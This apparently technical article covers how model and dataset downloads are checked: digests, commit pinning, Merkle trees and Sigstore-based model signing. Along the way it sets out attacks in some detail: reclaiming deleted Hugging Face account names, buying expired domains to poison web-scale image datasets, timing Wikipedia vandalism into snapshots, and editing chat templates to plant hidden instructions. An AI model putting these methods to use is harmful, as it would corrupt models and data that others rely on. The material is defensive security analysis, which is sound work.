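Ollama, a popular program for running models on a personal computer, checks digests by default. Its design is based on the registries that distribute software containers. Each model has a manifest that lists all its files, which Ollama calls layers, and the digest of each. The layers include the weights, the prompt template and the license.

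When a user pulls a model, Ollama fetches the manifest, downloads any layers that are not yet on the disk, and recomputes the SHA-256 digest of each new one. If a digest is wrong, Ollama deletes the layer and stops with an error. It does not rehash layers that were already there.

This check detects corruption, as well as tampering by an intruder who can alter the stored layers but not the manifest. It does not detect tampering by someone who controls the whole registry, because the manifest comes from there too. It also does not fix the version, because a tag such as "latest" can later point to a new manifest. Users can detect a change by noting the identifier that `ollama list` displays, which is the first 12 hexadecimal digits of the manifest's digest. An attacker making a billion trials a second could match those 48 bits in about three days. Ollama's API gives the full digest.

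### Branches, commits and pinning

According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, a download fetches the latest commit on main unless the user specifies a revision, which can be a branch, a tag or a commit identifier. Publishers can move branches and tags, so the same code may later load different weights. Only a full commit identifier always refers to the same contents.

The easiest way to find a model's commit identifier is to download the model once, because the client prints a path that contains it. In the documentation's example with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the identifier is 11c5a3d5811f50298f278a704980280950aedb10. Passing that string as the `revision` option pins the model to that commit. If the file is already cached under that commit, the client returns it without contacting the hub, so later changes on the hub cannot affect it.

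Pinning a model's weights may not pin its code. Some models need Python code from their repository, and a few take it from a different repository. For those few, the transformers library, Hugging Face's main library for running models, has a second option, `code_revision`. It defaults to `main`, so a user who pins only the weights can still receive new code.

Users who pin a commit also miss later fixes. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, the chat version's settings file omitted the end-of-reply marker from its list of stop signals, so in many programs the model kept writing past the end of its answer. A later commit corrected the file and reached users on main automatically, but anyone who had pinned the first commit had to learn of the correction and change the pin. A pinned download also fails if the publisher deletes the repository or erases its history.

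Updating a pin safely is harder for models than for source code, because a programmer can read the changes between two versions of a package, while comparing two versions of a model's weights shows only that the digest has changed. Most users can do little more than trust the publisher, test the new version and record its commit.

### Reused account names

A pin also protects against a change of owner. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that after an owner deleted an account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a different model at the old address.

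They described two ways this can happen. In one, the publisher deletes the account, and programs that load the model fail until a stranger takes the name. In the other, the publisher first transfers the model to a new account. Hugging Face redirects the old address to the new one, so programs keep working and their developers have no reason to update them. If somebody later registers the abandoned name and creates a model at the old address, the redirect ends and those programs receive the stranger's files. The second case is harder to notice because downloads never fail.

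The researchers tried the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers deploy Hugging Face models from a catalog. Both catalogs listed models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered such account names, uploaded models containing remote-access code, and deployed them through the catalogs, which gave them access to the machines running the models. Google responded by scanning daily for models with missing owners. The researchers also found thousands of public code repositories that referred to models vulnerable to the same attack. They recommended pinning commits and keeping copies in storage the user controls.

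### Pinned and unpinned downloads compared

Suppose a team writes two programs in January that load the same model. One loads main, and the other loads the commit that main pointed to that day. In June the team runs both on a new machine with an empty cache. Three things might have happened since January.

If the publisher changed the branch, the unpinned program loads the new files, which may be better or worse than the old ones, while the pinned program still loads January's files.

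If a stranger registers the name of a deleted account, a program that doesn't pin a commit loads the stranger's files without a warning. A program that pins a commit requests one that the stranger's new repository doesn't contain, so the hub returns an error. The stranger could upload a copy of the original history, but the program would then receive the original files. Putting different files under the same commit identifier would require a second preimage for SHA-1, which nobody is known to have found.

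**An intruder altered the hub's servers.** Intrusions do happen, and Hugging Face suffered one in July 2026. In the second event, the pin worked because the hub returned the correct files for the commit. An intruder with full control of the servers can send any file when a program requests January's commit. The client does not recompute the commit identifier, so both programs load the altered weights.

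Comparing the file with the digest in the hub's reply would help only if the intruder had changed the stored file but not the hub's records. An intruder who controls both can send the altered file with its correct size and digest. The client would find that the size matches, and if it also computed the digest, that would match too. But if the team had recorded the original file's digest in January, or copied it from somewhere the intruder does not control, the altered file's digest would not match it.

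| Event | Loads main | Loads pinned commit | Pinned commit, and recomputes January's digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher changes the branch | New files | January's files | January's files |
| Stranger takes the account name | Stranger's files, no warning | Error, or the original files | Error, or the original files |
| Intruder controls the hub | Altered files, no warning | Altered files, no warning | Mismatch, so the program can stop |

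The team already has a suitable digest in the commit identifier, which git computes from the contents of the repository, including the pointer files that hold the large files' SHA-256 digests. Git recomputes these identifiers when it receives data, and its extension for large files compares each download with the digest in the pointer. If the team fetched the repository with git and checked out January's commit, the altered weights would cause an error. Fetching with git normally takes about twice the disk space, because git keeps its own copy of every large file beside the one the program uses.

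## Datasets that are lists of web links

Many of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the images from the original websites. LAION-5B, the best-known example, lists 5.86 billion images. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), the German nonprofit LAION took the image links and their text descriptions from Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages. The earliest versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained on a subset of LAION's data.

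Publishers release lists instead of files because of cost and legal concerns. The images in LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes, other people own the copyright in many of them, and some show private individuals. A list is much smaller and leaves the copying to the user. But a website can change an image after the list is published, and the user's program cannot detect the change unless the list also contains a digest. Two people who download from the same list a year apart get different datasets under the same name.

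Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could use this gap to poison training data by slipping harmful examples into it. They also described an attack on datasets built from copies of Wikipedia. Maintainers of several large datasets responded by adding digests.

### Buying expired domains

The holder of a domain name pays a regular fee, and if the payments stop, anyone can register the name. An attacker can look through a published list for domains that have lapsed, buy one, and put new images at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives the attacker's images. TLS does not prevent this, because the new owner is entitled to a certificate for the domain, and the researchers obtained certificates for the ones they bought. The attacker cannot change the captions, which are in the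 list itself.

In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, each time from two data centers. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it, and then checked whether a registrar was offering it for sale.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Digests of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
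| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | Yes |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% | Yes |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | At least 0.17% | No |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | Added after the researchers' warning |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | At least 0.12% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | Added after the warning |
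| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | At least 0.02% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | At least 0.02% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | Perceptual hash only |

At July 2023 domain prices, $60 would have bought a year's control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 40,000 or 75,000 images respectively. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones can have them too. Compiling COYO-700M took nearly a year, and some domains lapsed during that time, so on the day it was released an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

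Changing 0.01% of a dataset is enough to do damage. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model like CLIP on it. They chose images whose captions suited the attack, all on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. In 60% of trials, the model gave a particular picture the wrong label the researchers had chosen. Attacks intended to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a particular picture as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

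They also bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every request with "not found", and logged who sent it. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack. They searched Conceptual Captions 3M for domains with both new owners and visibly different images and found one, which belonged to a speculator serving advertisements.

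### A digest for each item

As a defense, Carlini and colleagues proposed that the publisher compute each image's SHA-256 digest when first collecting it and add the digest to the list. The user's download program then hashes each image it receives and discards any that do not match. To get a different image past this check, someone who later buys a linked domain would need a second preimage, meaning a different file with the same digest.

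To detect a changed image, the digest has to be computed from the image itself. LAION-5B originally came with hashes, but LAION computed them from each image's URL and caption, so they would have stayed the same even if the website served a different image.

Most of the rejected images will be harmless, because websites alter their image files for ordinary reasons. A site might shrink its pictures to load faster, crop them for a new page layout, convert them to a newer format or strip out the camera data. Even saving a JPEG again at the same size usually changes its bytes, because the format discards some detail and rounds the rest each time. The digest then no longer matches, even if a person can't see the difference.

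Carlini and colleagues measured how many images a digest check would discard. They used Conceptual Captions 3M because they had its original files from 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original digest. Checking digests would have reduced the share of the dataset a user could keep from 88% to a third. Some of the 1.8 million changed images may have been advertisements or notices that the picture was gone, which a user would want to discard. But the researchers had found no attack in this dataset, so the check would have discarded all 1.8 million without stopping any known attack.

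Newer datasets have the same problem. The researchers had no original files for LAION-400M, only CLIP embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize what an image shows. By comparing embeddings, they counted 175 million modified images by April 2022, five months after the dataset's release. A digest check would have rejected all of these, as well as any images with changes too small to noticeably alter the embedding.

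**Perceptual hashes** avoid most of these false mismatches. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from the broad pattern of light and dark in a picture, so a resized copy gets the same or a very similar code. COYO-700M includes one for every image. Checking the code would catch a speculator's advertisement, but it offers little protection against a deliberate attack, because an attacker can adjust a harmful picture until its code matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues point out that such attacks exploit the same tolerance that lets harmless changes through.

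**Archived copies** avoid both problems. If the publisher stores the images and serves them as fixed files, the bytes never change, and a digest check gives no false alarms. Some datasets work this way, including YFCC100M, a collection of photos and videos from Flickr. But somebody has to pay for the storage and accept the legal risk, which the publishers of lists wanted to avoid. An archive also makes it harder for people to withdraw their pictures. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) recounts an argument by LAION-5B's developers that people could use a search tool to find their images and then ask for their removal from the dataset or the hosting website. Removing an image from the website keeps it out of later downloads from a list, but has no effect on an archive.

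### One digest for a whole dataset

Someone could alter a list that includes a digest for every item, so users need a way to check the list too. The publisher could hash the whole list and print that digest in a paper, but a user would need the entire list to check it. For LAION-5B, the SHA-256 digests alone would take up about 188 gigabytes.

A Merkle tree also reduces a dataset to one digest, but lets a user check a single item without the rest. Go's checksum database uses the same structure. Suppose a dataset has four images, A, B, C and D. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two digests end to end. The publisher computes:

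1. a digest for each image: a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D);
2. a digest for each pair: p = H(a ‖ b) and q = H(c ‖ d);
3. the root: r = H(p ‖ q).

The publisher then announces the root, r. Changing any image changes its digest, which changes the digest for its pair and then the root, so r commits the publisher to all four images and their order.

Suppose a user has r from the paper and has downloaded only image C. The publisher, or anyone else with the tree, can prove that C belongs to the dataset by sending two digests, d and p. The user hashes the downloaded image to get c, joins it with d and hashes again to get q, then joins p with q and hashes once more. If the result is r, the image is the one the publisher listed third. The user doesn't need A, B or D, and doesn't have to trust whoever sent the digests. A forger with a different image could send any values in place of d and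 p, but would have to find a second preimage at some step to get r.

Without an extra precaution, someone could present the joined digests a ‖ b as an image, and their hash would be p, a genuine part of the tree. Designers prevent this by putting one fixed byte in front of every item before hashing it and a different byte in front of every pair.

For the 5.86 billion images of LAION-5B, a proof takes at most 33 digests, or about one kilobyte. Per-image proofs would suit such datasets because, as Carlini and colleagues found, users rarely download the billion-image lists in full and mostly work with smaller selections, such as LAION-Aesthetics. The compiler of a selection could include a proof for each image, and users could check it against the original publisher's root. They could still check the surviving images when other links had died, because each image has its own proof. A re-encoded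 image would still fail the check, as it does with a plain list of digests.

### What current tools and datasets check

Most people download these datasets with img2dataset, a free program that accounted for about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. Carlini and colleagues added an option that compares each image's SHA-256 digest with an expected one. In version 1.47.0, described on PyPI's *img2dataset* page, the option is off by default. The program computes and saves a digest of every image, but compares it with the expected digest only if the user names the column of the list that holds the expected digests. The documentation suggests the check for those who want "to be extra safe" and warns that some rejected images are still good.

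The sample command there uses MD5, which protects against someone who buys a domain after the list is published, but not against a website owner who prepares two files with the same MD5 hash before the crawler visits.

Users also have to decide before downloading whether to check the images against the publisher's digests. By default, img2dataset resizes each image to 256 by 256 pixels and saves the resized version, so the file on disk no longer matches the publisher's digest. Someone who skipped the check can only compare the publisher's digests with those the program saved during the download.

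Even when a dataset includes digests, people may not use them. PubFig and FaceScrub had digests before the study, but neither came with an official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the digests. The PubFig script required a separate command to do so.

Only some newer datasets include hashes. CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images released in 2023, has a SHA-256 digest for each image, which its developers included to guard against poisoning. Three other large datasets from that year, MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, came out after the first version of the study and did not include digests.

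Researchers who use link-based datasets often have to deal with dead links first. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) drew 10,000 images from a newer edition of LAION's list and tested each address with a request that returns a file's headers but not the file. This shows that something is at the address but doesn't identify it. *Theia* (2026) describes a more careful downloader for Incidents1M, a dataset of disaster and accident photos. It guards against partial files and error pages saved as images, and when a link fails permanently, it takes another from the 1.7 million remaining. These precautions would not exclude an attacker's picture on a repurchased domain, because that picture is a complete and valid image.

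A list could also include each file's digest in its link. On the mailing list of curl, a widely used download program, one participant suggested putting the digest after a # sign at the end of the address. Programs do not send that part to the server, and older programs would ignore it and download the file unchecked. Another proposal puts the digest in the middle of the address, so that the link fails in any program that cannot check the digest.

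### Digests in Croissant metadata

Croissant is a standard format for describing machine learning datasets so that different programs can find and load them. Version 1.1 of MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) includes an optional field for each file's SHA-256 digest and strongly recommends using it for datasets with version numbers. It advises against a digest for any file that will still change, because an outdated digest could make a program reject a correct file. In its example of share prices with one file per year, only the files for finished years have digests.

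The Croissant format works well for archives but less well for lists of links. A single entry can describe a group of images, but it has no place for a digest of each one. An archive's digest covers all the images inside it, whereas the digest of a table of links covers only the table. A publisher could write a separate entry for every image, but this would be impractical for a dataset of five billion images.

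Even some of the specification's own examples contain invalid SHA-256 digests. Several have 32 hexadecimal digits, the length of an MD5 digest, instead of 64, and one is the word "sha256". A program that checked the real files against these digests would reject every file.

Hubs generate Croissant descriptions automatically, but these don't always include a usable digest. In Hugging Face's *Get Croissant metadata*, the example's SHA-256 field contains a link to a GitHub discussion. The entry describes a whole git repository, which has no single SHA-256 digest, and its address points to a branch whose contents can change. *Croissant Baker* (2026) uploaded seven datasets to Hugging Face and Kaggle and found that Hugging Face still filled the field with a placeholder link. Kaggle gave one MD5 digest for the entire archive, so a user who wants a single file has to download the whole archive to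 check it. The paper's tool writes a SHA-256 digest for every file, which shows that the hubs could do the same for datasets they store.

### Data that was bad when the list was made

The second attack that Carlini and colleagues described works even if every user checks every digest. Wikipedia asks people not to crawl its live pages and instead publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia, which many developers use to train language models. At the time of the study, it copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but if Wikipedia copies a page before they do, the vandalism stays in that copy permanently.

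An attacker can predict when a Wikipedia article will be copied, because Wikipedia announces when copying starts and several programs go through the articles in numerical order at nearly the same pace each time. An article reached five hours into the last copy will be reached about five hours into the next. The researchers' predictions were mostly correct to within about 30 minutes, and roughly a third of the corrections they examined took more than an hour. They made no edits, but estimated that an attacker could have got bad text into 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia did not limit or block the edits. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

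If Wikipedia published a digest of the finished copy, the poisoned text would still match it, because the attack came before the hashing. The researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding the copy back and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

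LAION-5B contained bad data from the start, even without an attack on the list. In December 2023 LAION withdrew the dataset after a researcher found that some of its links led to images of child sexual abuse. The images were already on those websites when the crawler visited, so checking them against digests recorded at that time would not have flagged them. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION and several child protection organizations compared the list with more than 16 million hashes of known illegal images and addresses for a new edition, released in August 2024. They removed the 2,236 links that matched. This method can remove only material that someone has already identified.

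## How a model is signed and the signature verified

A user who already knows the publisher's key or identity can use signatures to check each new release without getting a new expected digest. Hugging Face lets publishers sign individual commits. Since 2025, publishers have also been able to sign a whole model directory in the OMS format, usually with Sigstore.

### Signed commits on Hugging Face

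Git lets people write any name and email address into a commit. Hugging Face controls who can push to a repository, but its *Signing commits with GPG* points out that somebody with access could still push a commit under Elon Musk's name. To prove authorship, a publisher creates a key pair with GPG, a free program for PGP signatures. They upload the public key to their Hugging Face account and sign commits with the private key. The website marks a signed commit "Verified" if it can verify the signature and "Unverified" if it can't, and gives unsigned commits no label.

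The signature on a commit confirms who made the change and covers the contents of every file in the repository at that moment. But the signer may have edited only the description page and never looked at the weights, which a colleague added earlier in an unsigned commit. If the next commit is unsigned, the newest version of the model has no signature. The signature is also stored only in the git history, so someone who downloads the files with Hugging Face's Python client, or copies them from a shared drive, has no signature to check.

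People who used git had trouble finding the public keys. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user noted that GitHub publishes each user's keys at a predictable address and asked whether Hugging Face did the same. It did not, and the reply gave no date for adding the feature. As a result, git's own verification command could not find some of the keys, so its results could disagree with the website's. Users who rely on the website's label have to trust Hugging Face to hold the right key and report the result honestly, so the label gives no protection against an intruder who controls the hub.

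### Signing a model directory

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a specification for signing all the files of a model together. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published it in June 2025, two months after the first stable version of the signing tool. In OpenSSF's 2026 interview *Signing the Future*, project lead Mihai Maruseac said that some early adopters had used a trial format, which caused compatibility problems when the stable version used a different one. A separate specification should prevent such problems and let people write compatible tools in other programming languages.

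Suppose a small lab called Finch has finished a chat model and keeps it in a directory named finch-chat. The digests in this example are invented and shortened.

| File | Contents | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | Weights | 5e1c… |
| config.json | Architecture and other settings | 90b7… |
| tokenizer.json | Rules for splitting text into the units the model reads | c24f… |
| tokenizer_config.json | Tokenizer settings and the chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text the model receives | 17da… |

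An employee runs the command `model_signing sign finch-chat`. By default the tool uses Sigstore's public servers, and according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) and the project's other documentation, signing then goes as follows:

1. The tool hashes every file in the directory except git's own files. It can split very large files into pieces and hash the pieces separately.
2. It builds a manifest, which lists each file's path and digest, and puts it into a statement in a standard format called in-toto.
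3. It opens a login page, where the employee signs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, here release@finch.example at Google. Google returns a token, a short signed message confirming who logged in. An automated build can use a token from its build service instead.
4. The tool creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that binds the public key to release@finch.example and to Google. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
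5. The tool signs the statement with the private key, then discards the key.
6. It sends the signature, the certificate and a digest of what it signed to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor adds an entry and returns the time and an inclusion proof like those from Go's checksum database.
7. The tool saves the statement, signature, certificate and log proof in one file, model.sig, known as a bundle. Finch uploads it beside the four model files, which have not changed.

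The certificate will have expired long before most users download the model, but it only needs to have been valid at the moment of signing, which the log entry shows. Sigstore's *security-model.md* contrasts this with ordinary signing certificates, which last for years. Their owners have to guard a private key all that time and sign everything again before the certificate expires. If someone steals the key, the owner must also tell every user that the certificate has been revoked, which scales badly. Fulcio's certificates expire so quickly that nobody needs to revoke them.

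The signature covers whatever is in the directory when the tool runs. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore advises signing as soon as training ends. If Finch waited until publication, an insider could alter the weights in the meantime and Finch would sign the altered version.

### Verifying a download

A user who wants to check finch-chat gives the tool the directory, the signature file, the identity they expect and the provider that should have confirmed it. The tool then makes five checks:

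1. It checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, using Sigstore's root keys, which it obtains separately from the model.
2. It compares the identity and provider in the certificate with the ones the user named.
3. It checks the inclusion proof and confirms that the time of the log entry falls within the certificate's ten minutes.
4. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature on the statement.
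5. It hashes the files on the user's disk, builds a second manifest and compares it with the signed one.

The bundle contains the log proof, so the tool does not need to contact the log. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends verifying a model's signature when a hub receives the model, when someone chooses it for an application, and when someone builds another model from it. CoSAI would ideally add a check just before the weights are loaded into memory, which would catch changes made on the user's disk.

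The user must tell the tool which signer's identity to expect, because anybody with a Google account can produce a valid Sigstore signature. In *Signature verification*, IBM tells users of its Granite models to specify the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's login service. The login service matters because a user may trust IBM's to confirm that address, but not some other company's.

Users have to learn the signer's identity from a source the attacker does not control, just as they would an expected digest. If Finch gives its signing address only on the model's hub page, an intruder on the hub can change it. A user who noted the address at an earlier release, or found it on the lab's own website, would not be fooled.

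### What happens to altered copies

Suppose an intruder on the hub changes some values in model.safetensors. The bundle is still genuine, so the first four checks succeed. The fifth fails because the file's digest no longer matches the one in the manifest, which begins with 5e1c. If the intruder also edits the digest in the manifest, the fourth check fails because the signature no longer matches.

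Verification fails if a file has been deleted, just as it does if one has been changed. In *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the software company Red Hat signed a copy of an IBM Granite model, deleted config.json, ran the check again and got the error "Signature mismatch". Maruseac (2024), in *Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects*, warned that a simpler program could miss the deletion if it only looked up each local file in the signed list, because all the remaining files would be there.

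This strictness is inconvenient for people who download only part of a repository. CoSAI argues that separate digests should let users verify only the files they need, for example when a hub offers the same weights in several formats. But IBM's instructions for the current tool require users to fetch all the large files first and make sure they have not added, removed or modified any.

If the intruder leaves all four files alone and adds a fifth, chat_template.jinja, the check fails by default because the new file isn't in the signed manifest. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore unsigned files, which is useful for people who keep notes or logs in the same folder. With that option on, the check would pass and the model would run with the intruder's template, because recent versions of Hugging Face's transformers library use a separate template file of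 that name in preference to the template in tokenizer_config.json.

Publishers can also leave paths out of the signature. Since version 1.1.0, the bundle has recorded which paths the signer ignored, and the tool can skip them automatically during verification. An attacker can put anything in the skipped paths without causing a mismatch.

**An attacker re-signs the model.** An attacker changes the weights, signs the result with their Google account and replaces model.sig. The certificate and log entry are real, and the files match the manifest. Only the second check fails, because the certificate contains the attacker's address instead of release@finch.example. If the user had copied the expected identity from the attacker's page, verification would succeed.

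If the attacker has stolen Finch's Google account, all five checks pass. Sigstore's *Security model* states that Fulcio treats a valid login token as sufficient proof of identity. The new signature does appear in the public log under Finch's address, and Sigstore's *Threat Model* advises signers to watch the log for uses of their identity and to protect their accounts with two-factor login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* notes that the log can expose a rogue employee in the same way. But users who verify the altered model will accept it until someone at Finch notices the signature and warns them.

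Google, which helped develop the tool, overstated what the log can do when it wrote in April 2025 that the log makes it impossible to show different users different models. Sigstore's log accepts any number of signatures from the same identity, unlike Go's checksum database, which holds one digest for each version of a package. Finch, or someone using its account, could sign two versions of finch-chat and send one only to a chosen victim. Both signatures would be in the log, but someone would have to notice the extra one and ask what it was for.

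**A missing signature.** An attacker can also delete model.sig, which makes finch-chat look like an ordinary unsigned model. Signing protects against this only if users know that Finch signs its releases and refuse any copy without a signature. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model is true only for those users. Debian's apt automatically refuses a repository that used to be signed and no longer is, but the model signing tool runs only when someone calls it.

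Verification also depends on the tool reporting failures correctly. In version 1.0, the command-line program could detect a bad signature but still print that verification had passed and return a success code. An automated script that relied on that code would have accepted the model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

### Long-lived keys and company certificates

Publishers can use OMS without Sigstore. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues list the alternatives: certificates from a company's own authority, self-signed certificates and plain key pairs. The manifest and bundle format stay the same. Maruseac recommends Sigstore, and told OpenSSF that the other methods are a stopgap for organizations that don't have Sigstore yet or already sign their software another way.

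NVIDIA uses a company certificate for the models in its NGC catalog. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then pass them to the tool. In these instructions, the certificate comes from the catalog's own service, so someone who controlled that service could replace all three, though a user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice.

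| | Plain key pair | Company certificate | Public Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user needs in advance | Publisher's public key | Company's root certificate | Identity and provider |
| If the publisher loses the key | Every user needs a new public key | Company issues a new certificate under the same root | No lasting key to lose |
| If a thief takes the key or account | Thief can sign until users stop trusting the key | Thief can sign until the certificate expires or users learn that it was revoked | Thief can sign until the owner recovers the account, but each signature is logged |
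| What becomes public | Nothing beyond the signature file | Nothing beyond the signature file | Identity, time and digest, permanently |
| Signing without internet access | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verifying without internet access | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tool has Sigstore's current root keys |

A publisher can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the key on a hardware device that signs without revealing it. The tool has supported such devices since version 1.1.0. But there is still no public record of signatures, so if someone borrows the device and signs an altered model, the publisher may never find out.

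The public record is a drawback for companies that sign models for internal use. Anyone reading the log can see an employee's email address and the time of each signature, and could use them to guess when a team is preparing a release. Companies can avoid this by running their own Sigstore servers, which makes the log private but also prevents outsiders from auditing it. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for its version of the tool, describes a one-time setup after which users need only the server's address.

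Offline signing matters most to organizations that train models on machines with no internet connection. They can use a plain key or a company certificate to sign on the machine that produced the weights. To use public Sigstore, they would first have to move the files or their digests to a connected machine, and someone could tamper with them on the way.

### Why the manifest covers every file

Signing only the weights, which are usually by far the largest part of a model, leaves its other files open to tampering. An attacker who cannot change finch-chat's weights could still edit its chat template so that every conversation begins with a hidden instruction, perhaps to recommend a certain product. Changing config.json could alter when the model stops writing. Some models also come with Python files, which can do anything on the user's machine that the user's own programs can. Arif, Lou and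 Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, found that existing checks concentrate on weights and program files, leaving templates and configuration weakly protected.

Signing each file separately would cover the templates and settings, but an attacker could still mix files from different versions. Suppose Finch releases a second version with a new tokenizer, which numbers its text units differently. If an attacker combined the old weights with the new tokenizer, each file would have a valid signature from Finch, but the model would produce nonsense. Red Hat gives this kind of mixing as a reason to sign the files together. One signature over the whole manifest prevents it, because Finch never signed a manifest listing that combination.

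Signing a single archive of all the files would also prevent mixing, but users would need the whole archive to check any part of it. With a manifest, the tool can hash files in parallel and report which one is wrong. After correcting config.json, Finch still has to sign a new manifest, but the digests of the other three files stay the same.

The manifest covers only files in the directory, so it does not protect any code that the transformers library fetches from another repository.

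### What the Coalition for Secure AI proposes to add

A valid OMS signature on finch-chat confirms that Finch signed these exact files. It doesn't tell users how Finch trained the model or how well it works. CoSAI proposes signed statements, or attestations, for three kinds of claim:

- **Integrity:** the model has this digest.
- **Provenance:** the publisher made the model by this process from these inputs, such as a particular dataset and an earlier model.
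- **Other properties:** for example, the model reached a certain score on a benchmark.

Each claim includes the identity of whoever makes it, which could be someone other than the publisher. For example, an independent testing company could sign finch-chat's benchmark score.

The signature proves who made a claim but not that the claim is true, so verification will still succeed if Finch signs an invented score. CoSAI leaves it to users to decide whose claims they trust, and to stop trusting anyone who turns out to have made a false one. This works better for claims that others can test. Anyone with the weights can rerun a public benchmark, but few outsiders could find out whether Finch left a dataset off its list.

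CoSAI expects organizations to adopt signing in stages. They would begin by signing models as plain collections of files, then link each model to signed records of the models and data that went into it. Eventually their software could accept or reject models automatically based on these records. A hospital could, for example, refuse any model without a signed record of its training data. Maruseac told OpenSSF that a program called GUAC could also collect the signed records and, when a dataset turns out to be bad, list every model trained on it.

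The current format makes this awkward because each signature file holds only one statement. According to Maruseac, a model that has gone through many steps could end up with a few weight files and tens of signature files. In July 2026 the project was working on a single file to hold all the statements, which must be ready before version 2 of OMS can come out. Developers had proposed putting each statement on its own line, but an attacker could then delete an unfavorable test result without breaking the other signatures.

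The model's own signature could prevent such deletions by also covering the other statements. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal on the project's discussion page, ralphbean argued against this. People add statements throughout a model's life, such as a security scan a year after release, and each addition to a file covered by the original signature would make that signature fail. Under the proposal, every statement would have its own signature, and users would decide which statements a model must have and who must have signed them. A company that required a particular firm's security scan would then reject any copy of finch-chat from which someone had removed it.

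## How long it takes to hash large models and datasets

Computing a digest requires reading every byte of the file, so some developers don't run digest checks by default, to save time. Hugging Face gives this reason for its datasets library. Meta's *verify download* command checks downloaded Llama models, and its developers kept it separate from the download because checking Llama 3.1 405B takes several minutes. The time a check adds depends on where the data is when hashing starts and how fast it got there.

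### Hashing in sequence and in chunks

Each step of SHA-256 depends on the one before, so extra processor cores don't speed it up. Sigstore timed an early version of its model signing tool on a server with 48 virtual processors. Verifying a 14-gigabyte model in sequence took 11.8 seconds, or about 1.2 gigabytes a second.

The tool can also split a large file into chunks C₁ to Cₙ and compute

H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

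where H is again the hash function and ‖ joins digests. Each core can hash a different chunk, because no chunk depends on another. One core then hashes the joined digests, which for 14 chunks come to only 448 bytes. On the same server, this reduced the time from 11.8 seconds to 1.8. To change a chunk without changing the final digest, an attacker would still have to find a second preimage, for either the chunk or the list.

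A drawback of hashing in chunks is that users can't compare the result with the SHA-256 digest on Hugging Face, which is computed over the whole file. The publisher and the user also have to choose the same chunk size. Schrock (2025), in *change default shard size to 1GB*, raised the tool's default from about one megabyte to one gigabyte. Hashing became 5% to 87% faster, depending on the model, though increasing the chunk size beyond about 50 megabytes added little speed. The manifest also shrank by 99.9% because it listed far fewer chunks.

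### Timings for models of up to 2.3 terabytes

The most detailed measurements come from Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. The team, which includes developers of the signing tool, hashed complete model repositories with SHA-256 in one-gigabyte chunks and averaged five runs on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory. The last column is calculated from their figures.

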